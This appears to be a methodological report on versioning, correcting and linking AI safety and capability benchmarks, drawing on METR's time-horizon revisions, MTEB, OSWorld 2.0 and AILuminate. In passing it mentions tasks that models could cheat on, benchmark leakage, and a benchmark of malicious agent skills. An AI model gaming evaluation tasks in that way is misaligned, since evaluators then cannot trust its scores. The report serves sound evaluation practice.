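Correcting a fault immediately makes most sense when the fault is certain, material and easy to repair. Faults in graders and reference answers are usually the easiest, because the evaluator can re-grade saved answers, including those of models that no longer exist. If the fault is in what the model sees, such as a missing tax table, the evaluator has to run the models again. When Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it corrected them immediately and updated the scores of the affected models. The old results should remain available under the old release, as *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) provides for its own label corrections. An immediate correction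 is also right, even if it makes results less comparable, when the fault could lead someone to release a dangerous model.

Waiting for the next release is better if the faults are too small to affect a decision, or so numerous that repairing them one by one would keep changing the scale. When Epoch AI later found many more faults, it published a warning before correcting them. On 11 May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores after a human review. The corrected version came out a month later. For that month the published scores were known to be unreliable, but readers had been warned and had to deal with only one break in the scores. The delay was probably worthwhile, because the final update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, well above the share in the warning.

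The evaluator can also run a new indicator beside the old one without counting it towards the total. This suits saturated tests and new risks, because the old series continues while the evaluator finds faults in the new items and collects scores on both. Running both costs more, and a serious new risk stays out of the headline score until the next release. Publishing the uncounted result separately would reduce that problem.

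Retiring an indicator is often the only remedy once its items have leaked, as OpenAI did when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. But a developer can also drop a test because its model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that leading developers no longer report some older benchmarks, and that the motive could be saturation, cost or strategy. Anyone who retires an indicator should therefore publish the evidence for doing so and a final set of scores.

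### Who should decide, and when

The evaluator should choose among these options before seeing any scores on the new version, since choosing afterwards biases the comparison. This is difficult because people often find faults by reading a model's answers. If they read only the failures of one developer's model, the corrections will tend to favour that model. Reviewers can reduce this bias by also checking answers that passed, and by judging each item before they see how any model did on it. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's human reviewers formed a view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they read the transcripts.

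It also helps to write the rule for mid-cycle changes before the cycle begins. For example, the evaluator could commit to correcting a fault immediately if it could move any model across a decision threshold, and otherwise to leaving the correction for the next release.

A developer should not have the final say over a test that scores its own models. OpenAI's audits are credible because it published its methods, reported leakage in its own models and withdrew its recommendation, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have been as thorough with a benchmark that favoured its models. The test's publisher is a better choice, though publishers also have reasons to overlook faults. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the whole benchmark judged 15% to 24% of its cases unsolvable, reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. A sensible arrangement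 is for the publisher to accept evidence from anyone, answer it in public, and leave the verdict on each item to reviewers who don't work for a developer being scored.

Specialists can settle whether a tax answer is right, but they have less authority over what counts as a good reply to someone in distress. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) had members of community groups in Montreal label street scenes, including for qualities on which people disagree. Mushkani argues that affected communities should help revise such categories through a set procedure that produces a new version. For a test about self-harm, that could mean consulting people who have used a crisis line as well as clinicians. Consultation takes time, so it suits a scheduled release better than an urgent correction.

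The evaluator will discover some faults only after seeing how a correction changes the scores. The evaluator can then no longer decide blind whether to make the correction, so they should publish every affected model's score with and without it.

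## Versioning a suite and recording its changes

An outsider can check a change to the instrument only if there is a record of the earlier version. The evaluator has to make most of that record before the first run, because an old set-up is very hard to reconstruct once people have edited it. At that stage they freeze the release, identify every part of the instrument, write rules for changing it and register the planned analysis. They archive the results during the runs and publish a record of each change after making it.

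### Freezing a release

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, and checks for unsafe side effects, such as leaking a password. The agent works on an Ubuntu desktop with imitation websites that the team built, including an email service and a bank. A score can therefore change because someone fixed a task, updated a website, edited the testing code or altered the desktop.

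For each release, the team publishes a manifest, a short file that lists one version each of the task set, the website code and the testing code, along with the desktop image for each provider of virtual machines. The manifest also includes hashes of the tasks. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. To correct something, the team creates a new manifest and leaves the old one unchanged. Scores are comparable only within one release. Each run also logs the release, provider and image it used, so readers can tell official results from those of a modified local copy.

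Each version name is a tag, a label for one exact state of the code. In common version-control software, the owner of a repository can usually move a tag to different code, although the team calls its tags immutable. Anyone who kept the old manifest could detect a resulting change to the tasks by recomputing their hashes.

Some parts of this benchmark are not frozen. Agents can search the open web, which changes every day, and language models judge work worth 11.53% of the total score. A manifest can specify the judge model, but the company that provides it can still retire it. Yuan and colleagues compared four candidate judges with human annotators and found score-weighted agreement of 93.6% to 98.6%. If those rates hold for the whole benchmark, switching from the best judge to the worst would move an agent's average score by at most about 0.9 points out of 100. The switch could have a larger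 effect on the headline figure, the share of tasks an agent fully completes, because a single failed check fails the whole task.

### Identifying every part of the instrument

It is easy to overlook a detail that affects scores. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) explain in *Maintaining MTEB* that the maintainers had trouble reproducing the scores developers had reported for their own models. Some models expect a prefix such as "query:" before each text, and one family, BGE, scored much worse than reported until the maintainers added support for prefixes.

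MTEB versions the task (including its scoring procedure), the dataset, the model and the code separately, which helps a reader find out why two results differ. If only the dataset version differs, someone changed the data, perhaps by removing duplicates, and the scoring procedure is the same. A single version number for the whole suite would show only that something had changed. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they have to trust a company to keep serving the same version of a model that runs on its servers.

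The version record for a safety suite should include the rubric, the grader model and its full prompt, the scaffold, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the treatment of crashes and the formula for the total score. Asking a colleague to reproduce an old result using only this record can reveal missing entries.

### What the hash of a private test set proves

An evaluator can publish the hash of a test set while keeping the test secret. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Suppose an evaluator publishes the hash of 1,000 hidden prompts in January and shows the file to an auditor in December. If the auditor computes the same hash, the prompts have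 not changed since January.

Until outsiders see the file, they have only the evaluator's word that it matches the hash. Even a confirmed match doesn't prove that the evaluator sent the prompts in the file to the model, that no developer had seen them, that they were good prompts, or that the grader marked the replies correctly.

Hashes can identify matching content but cannot show whether its label is correct. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged public collections of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities, and used hashes to find duplicates. In 34 cases, skills with the same content, apart from formatting, had been labelled malicious in one collection and benign in another. The team could not tell from the hashes which label was right, so it left all 34 out of the benchmark.

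Hashes also change after edits that don't matter. The malicious skills in these collections had 7,562 distinct hashes, but only 7,539 after Wang and colleagues standardised the formatting. A changed hash shows that someone edited a file, but the evaluator still has to explain whether the edit affected the test.

If the evaluator hashes each item separately, they can show that, say, 960 of 1,000 prompts are the same as last year. But outsiders can then hash a prompt they suspect is in the set and look for a match. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random string to each item before hashing it. Unchanged items have to keep the same string in the next release, or their hashes will change. The rubric and answer key need hashes too, since editing them can change scores even when the prompts stay the same. The evaluator should publish all the hashes somewhere they can't later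 edit them.

### Version numbers and rules for changes

Inspect Evals is an open library of more than 200 evaluation tasks for Inspect, AISI's testing software. Under the library's *Task Versioning* policy, every task has a version made of a number and a letter, such as 1-C. Contributors raise the number when a change may make scores incomparable with earlier ones. They advance the letter when they change how users run the task, for example by renaming a setting. Neither part ever resets, so after a change in scoring, 1-C becomes 2-C, not 2-A.

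A reader can therefore compare a score from 1-C with one from 1-D. A score from 2-C may not be directly comparable with either, according to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*. UK AISI's software saves the version in the log of each run.

Any such scheme depends on contributors recognising which changes affect scores. MTEB's code uses semantic versioning, in which the first part of a number such as 2.1.4 rises for changes that break existing uses, the second for new features and the third for small fixes. Chung and colleagues admit that releases numbered as minor ones or fixes sometimes contained breaking changes, mainly during a large rewrite to cover more languages, which confused and frustrated frequent users. An evaluator can catch some of these mistakes by automatically re-grading a fixed set of saved answers after every edit. If verdicts change by more than the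 grader's usual noise, the comparability number should go up, even if the contributor expected no effect. Re-grading won't catch changes to prompts or scaffolds, because these alter the answers themselves.

It helps to decide in advance which changes require a new version. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026), a benchmark for machine learning that detects faults in power grids, requires one for any change to the labels, the metrics, the rules for which samples count, or the split between training and test data. Adding another grid may leave the existing results unchanged, because the benchmark has no overall score. The current release, 1.1.0, has new data splits for testing transfer between grids. Results that didn't depend on those splits are still labelled 1.0.0.

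A safety evaluator could adapt these rules as follows:

| Event | New version? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits an item, label, rubric or scoring formula | Yes, for every indicator that uses it |
| The evaluator replaces a grader model, or its vendor retires it | Yes, for every indicator it grades |
| The evaluator adds an indicator | Yes for the suite's total, no for the existing indicators |
| The developer updates the model being tested | No, but the result goes under a new model name or date |
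| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation | No |
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in a prompt | Yes, because the model sees it |

The last rule covers even edits that seem harmless, because an evaluator who exempted them would have to decide each time what is harmless, and could be wrong. NAEP's staff presumably thought it harmless to put their old reading questions in a new context.

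### Registering the analysis

Even if the suite stays fixed, the evaluator could wait to see the scores before choosing which models to compare, which failed runs to drop or which average to report as the main result. The evaluator can instead record these choices in a registered analysis plan, a dated document deposited with a third party before the first run.

For a refusal test, the plan might specify that each model answers each of 1,000 prompts once, at the developer's default settings. If a filter blocks a prompt, the result counts as safe, but the evaluator reports the number of blocked prompts separately. The evaluator retries a crashed run up to twice and counts it as missing if it still fails. The evaluator will call model B safer than model A only if B's lead exceeds the 95% margin of error.

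Oelhaf and colleagues built similar rules into their benchmark. When they report only one trained model in a category, they choose it by its score on validation data, never by its test score. If a trained model does worse than always guessing the most common answer, they flag the result but keep it.

An evaluator may have good reasons to depart from its plan, and can do so openly by publishing both the planned result and the revised one, much as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A plan offers little protection if the evaluator has already run the test in private, so the plan should list the models and results that staff have seen.

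### Archiving the records

Others can recompute a score or re-grade the replies only if the evaluator saves the prompts exactly as sent, the full replies, the grader's verdicts and the versions from the manifest. The archive should also include errors and repeated attempts, since dropping failed runs can change a score. For an agent, it should also include every tool call and its result.

Evaluators can't rely on finding this material elsewhere later. Two of the collections that Wang and colleagues used had published labels for malicious skills but not the skills themselves. The team recovered 236 of these skills only because the collections' original authors could still supply old research snapshots.

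Published results need archiving too. Ghosh and colleagues left AILuminate's first grades out of their paper because MLCommons may update the results on its website when problems arise. Updating them makes sense for someone choosing a chatbot today, but anyone who later wants to know a chatbot's grade at launch will need a dated copy.

### AILuminate's plans for upkeep

An appendix to the paper by Ghosh and colleagues lists ways the benchmark could fail, with possible remedies, and marks which remedies MLCommons has adopted. MLCommons is to add new prompts periodically and compare results on old and new ones statistically to detect leaked prompts. It is also to retest all chatbots periodically, in case a developer has changed one without changing its name, and to update the tests as users' behaviour changes. It has not adopted a proposal to search the internet for leaked prompts. The appendix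 also describes periodic reviews that lead to new prompts and a new numbered release.

These are plans so far. The paper reports no comparison of old and new prompts and no retest. The evidence that MLCommons adopted the measures is a "yes" beside each one, affirmed by "Peter and Kurt". The entries are dated 30 January 2015, five years before MLCommons began. The year is presumably a mistake for 2025, but the error would matter to anyone checking whether a measure was in place before the first tests.

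Suppose a chatbot gives violating replies to 1.2% of 1,000 old prompts and 3% of 1,000 new ones. The gap of 1.8 points is larger than its margin of error of about 1.3 points, so it is probably not due to chance. With only 200 new prompts, the margin would be about 2.5 points and the same gap would be inconclusive.

As with FrontierMath's withheld problems, even a clear gap in scores may only mean that one set is harder. A control model can help distinguish a difference in difficulty from a leak, and MLCommons included one in its first results, an early version of OLMo, whose training data are public. If OLMo also does much worse on the new prompts, they are probably harder, but if it does equally well on both sets, a leak becomes more likely.

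If MLCommons has changed the prompts since it last tested a chatbot, it should first retest the chatbot on the old release of the prompts, to measure the effect of any unannounced update to the chatbot separately from the effect of the new prompts.

### A one-page change record

Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* asks contributors to describe each change that affects users, next to the name of the evaluation and, where relevant, its new version. This is enough to warn readers that scores may not be comparable. The library's maintainers can hardly do more, because they don't know every score that people have produced with its tasks. An organisation that publishes its own scores can also report how much they changed.

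The following record is for an invented change to the rubric of a chatbot test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator and version | Safe replies about medicine overdoses, 3-B to 4-B |
| What changed | Old rubric: the reply must advise seeing a doctor. New rubric: if the user may already have taken an overdose, the reply must also tell them to call emergency services or a poison helpline immediately. |
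| What stayed the same | All 1,000 prompts (same hash), the grader model, the settings and the formula |
| Why | A doctor found replies that passed although they told a user who described an overdose to book an appointment. |
| Who decided | The head of the benchmark proposed the change and three outside doctors approved the wording. No developer took part. |
| Results already seen | All scores on the old rubric, and 200 replies from model P. Nobody saw a score on the new rubric before the team fixed the wording on 11 May 2026. |
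| Scores affected | Models P, Q and R. The team re-graded the saved replies of P and Q on 12 May. It had not saved R's replies. |
| Old and new values | P: 93.0% to 84.0% (95 replies newly fail, 5 newly pass). Q: 89.0% to 87.5% (19 newly fail, 4 newly pass). R: 81.0% to unknown. |
| Grader noise | Grading P's replies twice with the old rubric changed 9 verdicts in 1,000. |
| Comparisons withdrawn | The April statement that P is safer than Q; R's ranking against P and Q; any chart that joins versions 3 and 4 |
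| Comparisons that remain | P against Q on version 4, provisionally |

The new rubric only adds a requirement, so no reply should newly pass. The few that do are consistent with grader noise, which is much too small to explain P's 95 new failures. The standard did become stricter, and the change affected P far more than Q.

Q now leads P by 3.5 points, but the reviewers had read only P's replies and wrote the new requirement in response to P's mistakes, much as Anthropic revised its graders after reading Sonnet's transcripts. The comparison is therefore provisional until the team runs both models on fresh prompts.

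Because of a gap in the archive, R can be scored on version 4 only if its developer still offers the model.

### Time, storage and secrecy

The main burden is probably staff time. For the invented change, someone has to read the 123 replies whose verdicts changed, which might take a day, and outside doctors have to agree on the wording. Even MTEB, which has had more than 170 contributors, mislabelled some of its releases. A small team should prioritize the manifest and the saved replies, because it can't recreate them later but can still write a change record a month late.

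Storing a chatbot's replies costs little. If each reply takes up two kilobytes, the 12,000 replies in an official AILuminate test come to 24 megabytes. Agents produce much more data. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. With a half-megabyte screenshot after each call, one run of all 108 tasks would take up about 17 gigabytes. Most organisations can still afford to store that much, although copies of the virtual machines would take up more space.

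If the items are too dangerous to release, the evaluator can still publish each item's verdict under a random ID number, so that anyone can recompute the score without seeing a prompt or a reply. The change record can give the number of edited items, the general reason for the edits and their effect on each model's score. Outsiders can't check from this record whether the edits were justified, so the evaluator could show the old and new items to an independent specialist with permission to see them, who would confirm the record under their own name.

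Licences can also prevent an evaluator from publishing some items. Wang and colleagues track whether a skill belongs in their benchmark separately from whether they may redistribute it. An evaluator who can't redistribute an item can publish its hash, so that anyone who obtains the item from the original source can check that it is the same one.

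## Linking scores from the old version to the new one

In the invented change record, the team could score models P and Q on the new rubric because it had saved their replies. Saved replies don't help once the prompts, tasks or scaffold have changed, because the models never faced the new ones. The evaluator then has to link the two releases in some other way or tell readers that no link exists. The options, from strongest to weakest, are:

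| Method | What the evaluator needs | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge run | Both complete releases, and several models that still run | Models outside the bridge would shift like those in it |
| Unchanged items | Items that are identical in both releases | These items represent the rest and are as hard as before |
| Statistical model of item difficulty | Results for each item, and some way to place old and new items on one scale | A model's lead over another is the same on every kind of item |
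| Splicing | Two series of scores that meet somewhere | The shift at the join applies to the whole of the old series |
| Declared break | Nothing | Nothing, but the trend ends there |

### Bridge runs and link error

A model in a bridge run needs no conversion, because it has a real score on each release. Conversion is for models that were tested only on the old release, usually because their developers have since retired them.

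Suppose five models score 10, 9, 7, 5 and 4 points lower on release 2 than on release 1. The average fall is 7 points, so a retired model that scored 90% on release 1 would get an estimated 83% on release 2. This estimate has two sources of uncertainty. The five falls have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so their average has a standard error of about 1.1. The retired model's own fall might also differ from the average by about 2.5 points. Together these give an uncertainty of √(1.1² + 2.5²), or about 2.8 points. This is the *link error*, the uncertainty that connecting two releases adds to a trend.

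If the errors are independent, the standard error of the change from an old model to a new one is

SE(trend) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²)

SE₁ is the standard error of the old model's score on release 1, SE₂ is the standard error of the new model's score on release 2, and LE is the link error. The OECD's PISA, which tests the skills of 15-year-olds in many countries, uses a link error in the same way when it reports trends.

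With 200 items per release, the standard errors for scores of 90% and 84% were 2.1 and 2.6 points. A link error of 2.8 points raises the standard error of the trend from 3.4 to 4.4 points and its 95% margin from 6.6 to about 8.5. The new model's 84% is only 1 point above the retired model's estimated 83%, which is too small a difference to establish from this bridge which model is safer.

Using more items would reduce SE₁ and SE₂, and would reduce the link error to the extent that the five falls differed by chance. But if the new release really affects models differently, a larger bridge only estimates the average fall more precisely, and nobody can know how a particular retired model's fall would have differed from that average.

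All converted scores share part of the link error. If the evaluator converts the scores of 50 retired models, all 50 depend on the same average fall, so their mean is still uncertain by at least 1.1 points. This shared part cancels out when readers compare two retired models, but the original release 1 scores are better for that comparison.

The evaluator should choose bridge models from several developers and across the whole range of scores, because five similar models provide little evidence of how a much weaker model's scores would compare between releases. Running both releases of the evaluation in the same week is also safer than reusing an old score for release 1, because the developer may have updated the model since then.

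### METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon suite with version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a skilled person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect.

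METR re-estimated the scores of 14 of the 33 models that had been scored on version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and other models had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR ran two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before OpenAI retired them, but only on the old infrastructure.

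For seven models, METR lists the two estimates side by side, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The geometric mean of the seven changes is a fall of only 4%. Using this average to convert the remaining 19 models' scores would barely change them, although the individual changes ranged from −57% to +55%. The weakest models' scores fell and the stronger ones' rose, so a conversion would have to depend on the model's horizon. This agrees with the slope above 1 that Costa found for this pair of versions.

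Mixing scores from the two columns can mislead badly. A reader who takes GPT-5's horizon from a 2025 article (138 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5's from the new release (320 minutes) will conclude that Opus can handle tasks 2.3 times as long. The ratio is 2.1 on version 1.0 and 1.5 on version 1.1. The opposite mix, with GPT-5 on 1.1 and Opus on 1.0, gives 1.35.

These differences matter more when someone uses them to calculate a rate of progress. The two models came out 109 days apart, so a ratio of 2.3 would mean that horizons double every 90 days, and a ratio of 1.5 every 188 days. Two models are a poor basis for a trend anyway, since the 95% interval for Opus on version 1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. But the mixed comparison adds a further error that the intervals around the individual scores don't include.

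### Tasks or infrastructure?

METR changed the tasks and the infrastructure at the same time, so the table above cannot show which change moved a score. To separate them, METR ran three models in all four combinations. The horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Old tasks, old infrastructure | Old tasks, new infrastructure | New tasks, old infrastructure | New tasks, new infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
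| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

From the first column to the last, o3's horizon rose by 27%, from 94 to 119, which is slightly different from its headline value of 121. If METR had changed the tasks first, the new tasks would have raised the horizon by 23% and the new infrastructure by another 3%. If it had changed the infrastructure first, that step would have lowered the horizon by 17%, and the new tasks would then have raised it by 53%. The effect of the new tasks therefore has no single value, because it depends on the order of the changes.

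METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the tasks and to random noise, and only a relatively small share to the infrastructure. Results on the new tasks support this, because all three models scored nearly the same in Vivaria and Inspect. Results on the old tasks support it less. METR ran five models on those tasks in both systems, and moving to Inspect changed their horizons by between −35% (GPT-4o) and +34% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), with an average change of about −6%. A change of infrastructure that hardly affects the trend may therefore still matter for an individual model.

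Some of this is run-to-run noise. METR's published intervals can't be used to measure how much, because they include the uncertainty from sampling different tasks, and here the tasks were the same. Comparing the two systems task by task is a better check. When METR did this, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

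Running every bridge model in all four combinations takes twice as many runs as running it on the two complete releases. An evaluator can use fewer runs by following METR, which ran all the bridge models on the new release and only three in the mixed combinations. Three models are enough to detect a large effect of the infrastructure, but too few to show how that effect varies.

### Keeping some items unchanged

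If no old model is available for a bridge, the evaluator can compare an old model with a new one on the unchanged items that both took, called *anchors*. Of the 170 tasks in version 1.0, 102 were carried into version 1.1 unchanged. For another 13, METR revised only its estimate of how long a person needs. A model that METR never re-ran therefore has valid results on 115 of the 228 tasks in the new suite. METR has published the data for both versions, so an outsider could use these 115 tasks to compare a retired model with a current one. This link is weaker than a bridge run because the infrastructure would still differ.

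Anchors, the items kept in both versions, work only if they represent the rest of the suite, and often they don't. Evaluators tend to keep items that nobody complained about, which may be the easier ones, and to replace items that had unclear instructions or that models cheated on. If a new model passes nearly all the anchors, its score on them gives only a lower bound on its improvement.

Anchor items must also be as hard as they were before. NAEP's question about acid rain became easier although nobody had changed it, and its old reading questions seem to have become harder in a new context. For AI models, the obvious danger is that an anchor has leaked into the training data. Anchors have to stay in use longer than other items, which gives them more chances to leak.

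The evaluator can measure how stable the anchors are by calculating how much each one's difficulty has shifted relative to the others. If the shifts have a standard deviation of s across k anchors, the link error is about s/√k. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 40 anchors give a link error of 1.6 points and 10 anchors give 3.2. This formula assumes the shifts are independent, and a leak of the whole set would break that assumption by making every anchor easier at once. The spread of the shifts would then look small, but the link would be wrong by the full amount of the shared shift.

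An evaluator who sees the results and then drops the anchors that shifted most can move the trend in either direction, so the rule for dropping anchors belongs in the registered plan.

The time horizon suite shows how much can depend on a few items. When METR recalculated each model's horizon without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most results moved by no more than 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR considers these scores legitimate rather than the result of a leak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation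 problems elsewhere. Even so, an evaluator who had chosen mostly public tasks as anchors would have got a very different trend from one who chose private tasks.

### Modelling the difficulty of each item

Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test taker together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance p that test taker j passes item i depends only on the difference between the two:

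log(p/(1 − p)) = abilityⱼ − difficultyᵢ

The evaluator can use the anchors to estimate how a retired model would have scored on the new items. Suppose model A handled 80% of the anchors safely before its developer retired it, and model B handles 90% of the anchors and 70% of the new items safely. For simplicity, this example assumes that items within each set are equally hard. On the scale of log(p/(1 − p)), B scores 2.20 on the anchors and 0.85 on the new items, so the new items are harder by 1.35. A scored 1.39 on the anchors, so it would score 1.39 − 1.35 = 0.04 on the new items, or 51%.

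Linking the scores this way assumes that model B's lead over model A is the same on every item. That may not be true if the anchors are blunt requests and the new items are disguised ones. The calculation will give a precise answer either way, so the evaluator should first check on other models whether a lead on blunt requests carries over to disguised ones.

METR's time horizon rests on a similar model, except that it takes the difficulty of a task from the time a person needs. As METR sets it out, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is given by

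log(p/(1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is 50%, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In principle, anchors are unnecessary because any new task with a known human time has a place on the scale. A two-hour horizon should therefore mean the same on any suite.

Version 1.1 cut the horizon of one GPT-4 model by more than half, so equal human times do not guarantee equal difficulty. The human times are also uncertain, because METR measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the other 26. METR later found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours might take two.

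Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. They used METR's public results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart gives both steps the same height. Their predictions on held-out groups of tasks were better than those of a straight-line version of METR's model on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

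This may partly explain why the GPT-4 models' estimated horizons fell between versions. These horizons lie in or near the flat region, where a small change in the success rate changes the estimate a lot. A drop from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may therefore reflect only a slight difference in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts carry less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share is 83%. Running each anchor eight times instead of four therefore does little to strengthen a link, and adding more anchors is a better use of the extra runs.

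No such model is guaranteed to hold for items outside the range of its data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is could become flat or steep beyond the current limit of about 30 hours.

### The trend, and the spliced early models

The move to version 1.1 made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the horizon doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, where 20% is the reduction in the doubling time. Horizons grew about 4.6-fold per year on the old version and 6.9-fold on the new one. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

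The cause is visible in the table of seven models, where estimates fell for the early models and rose for most of the recent ones, making the line between them steeper. METR added tasks without rigid selection rules, so it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It considers the new suite better overall, but accepts that the suite now estimates a slightly different quantity. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because the old suite had so few long tasks that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate, compared with 2.3 times on the new one.

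The new figure of 131 days lies within the old version's 95% interval of 129 to 211, but METR cautions against concluding from this that the two versions agree. The interval describes how far the result could move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their older tasks, so chance alone should have moved the result much less. The sets of models also differ somewhat, because METR re-estimated fewer than half of them. Fitting both trends to the same models, which the public data allow, would remove this second difference.

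METR had no version 1.1 scores for the years before 2023, so it spliced the series. In a splice, the evaluator joins the old scores to the new ones, usually after rescaling the old series so that a model tested on both versions has the same score in each. If that model scored 50 on the old version and 40 on the new one, the evaluator multiplies every earlier score by 0.8. Statistical agencies commonly use this method when they change the basket of goods behind a price index.

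METR carried the version 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 into the new series without rescaling them, and marked those points on its chart. The doubling time over the whole period from 2019 was 196 days on both versions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three earliest points are identical in both series and a line over seven years depends heavily on its end points. The whole-period figure also does not show the change since 2023.

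The long-run doubling time is fairly secure despite the splice. The two GPT-4 models are the oldest with scores on both versions, and their horizons fell to 42% and 65% of the old values, or about half on average. If the horizons of the three earlier models had fallen by as much, the whole period would contain roughly one more doubling than the 12 or 13 it has now, and the doubling time would be nearer 180 days. But GPT-2's horizon may have hardly changed, because it can do only tasks that take a person seconds, and METR added nothing to the separate collection that contains them. A splice would be far riskier at the recent end, where rescaling by the change in GPT-5's score would raise every older score by 55%, while rescaling by the change in Claude Opus 4.5's would raise them by only 11%.

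### A correction that needed no link

In March 2026, about five weeks after releasing version 1.1, METR changed the scores again. It had realised that the formula for fitting each model's success curve mistakenly included a regularization penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves a little too shallow. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% near the longest available tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty had therefore inflated the horizons of strong models, and it had tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

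In this report's terms, this was a change of aggregation. METR had the result of every attempt, so it could apply the corrected formula to all of them, including attempts by models that no longer exist. The old and new figures come from the same attempts, so their difference has no sampling error or link error. Outsiders can do the same, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's chart from these public files.

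METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 after the correction and noted the change in a 3 March entry in its list of updates. The horizons in the tables above date from January, so they are not directly comparable with figures published under the same name in April. Between the two, a model's horizon could fall by up to a fifth even though the model, the tasks and the runs had not changed. The January doubling time of 131 days is probably also a little too short, because the penalty had raised the horizon estimates for the latest models and lowered those for the earliest. The numbering rules of Inspect Evals would have required a new version number for this correction.

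People can also use stored attempts to see how much a score depends on the formula. METR tried about a dozen reasonable ways of fitting the success curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and most alternatives gave a lower horizon than the official figure. This range is larger than the correction, and an evaluator could exploit it by choosing a formula after seeing the results. Anyone who suspects this can run the other formulas on the stored attempts.

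### Declaring a break

Sometimes no link is good enough, as with NAEP's 1986 reading scores. The honest choice is to declare a break between the old and new scores when the old models are no longer available, the two versions share few items, and the new items test something different.

Zhu and colleagues recommend treating scores produced under different conditions as incomparable by default. Hardware benchmarks such as MLPerf and 3DMark record the system, the software and the benchmark version with every result, and they argue that each agent score should likewise be reported with the versions of its scaffold and environment. Readers can then see which scores are comparable without knowing the benchmark's history.

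A break between versions should be visible wherever the scores appear. On a chart, the old and new scores are drawn as separate, unconnected lines. In a table, the two versions get separate columns. Renaming the indicator also helps, because people who copy a score often leave out the version.

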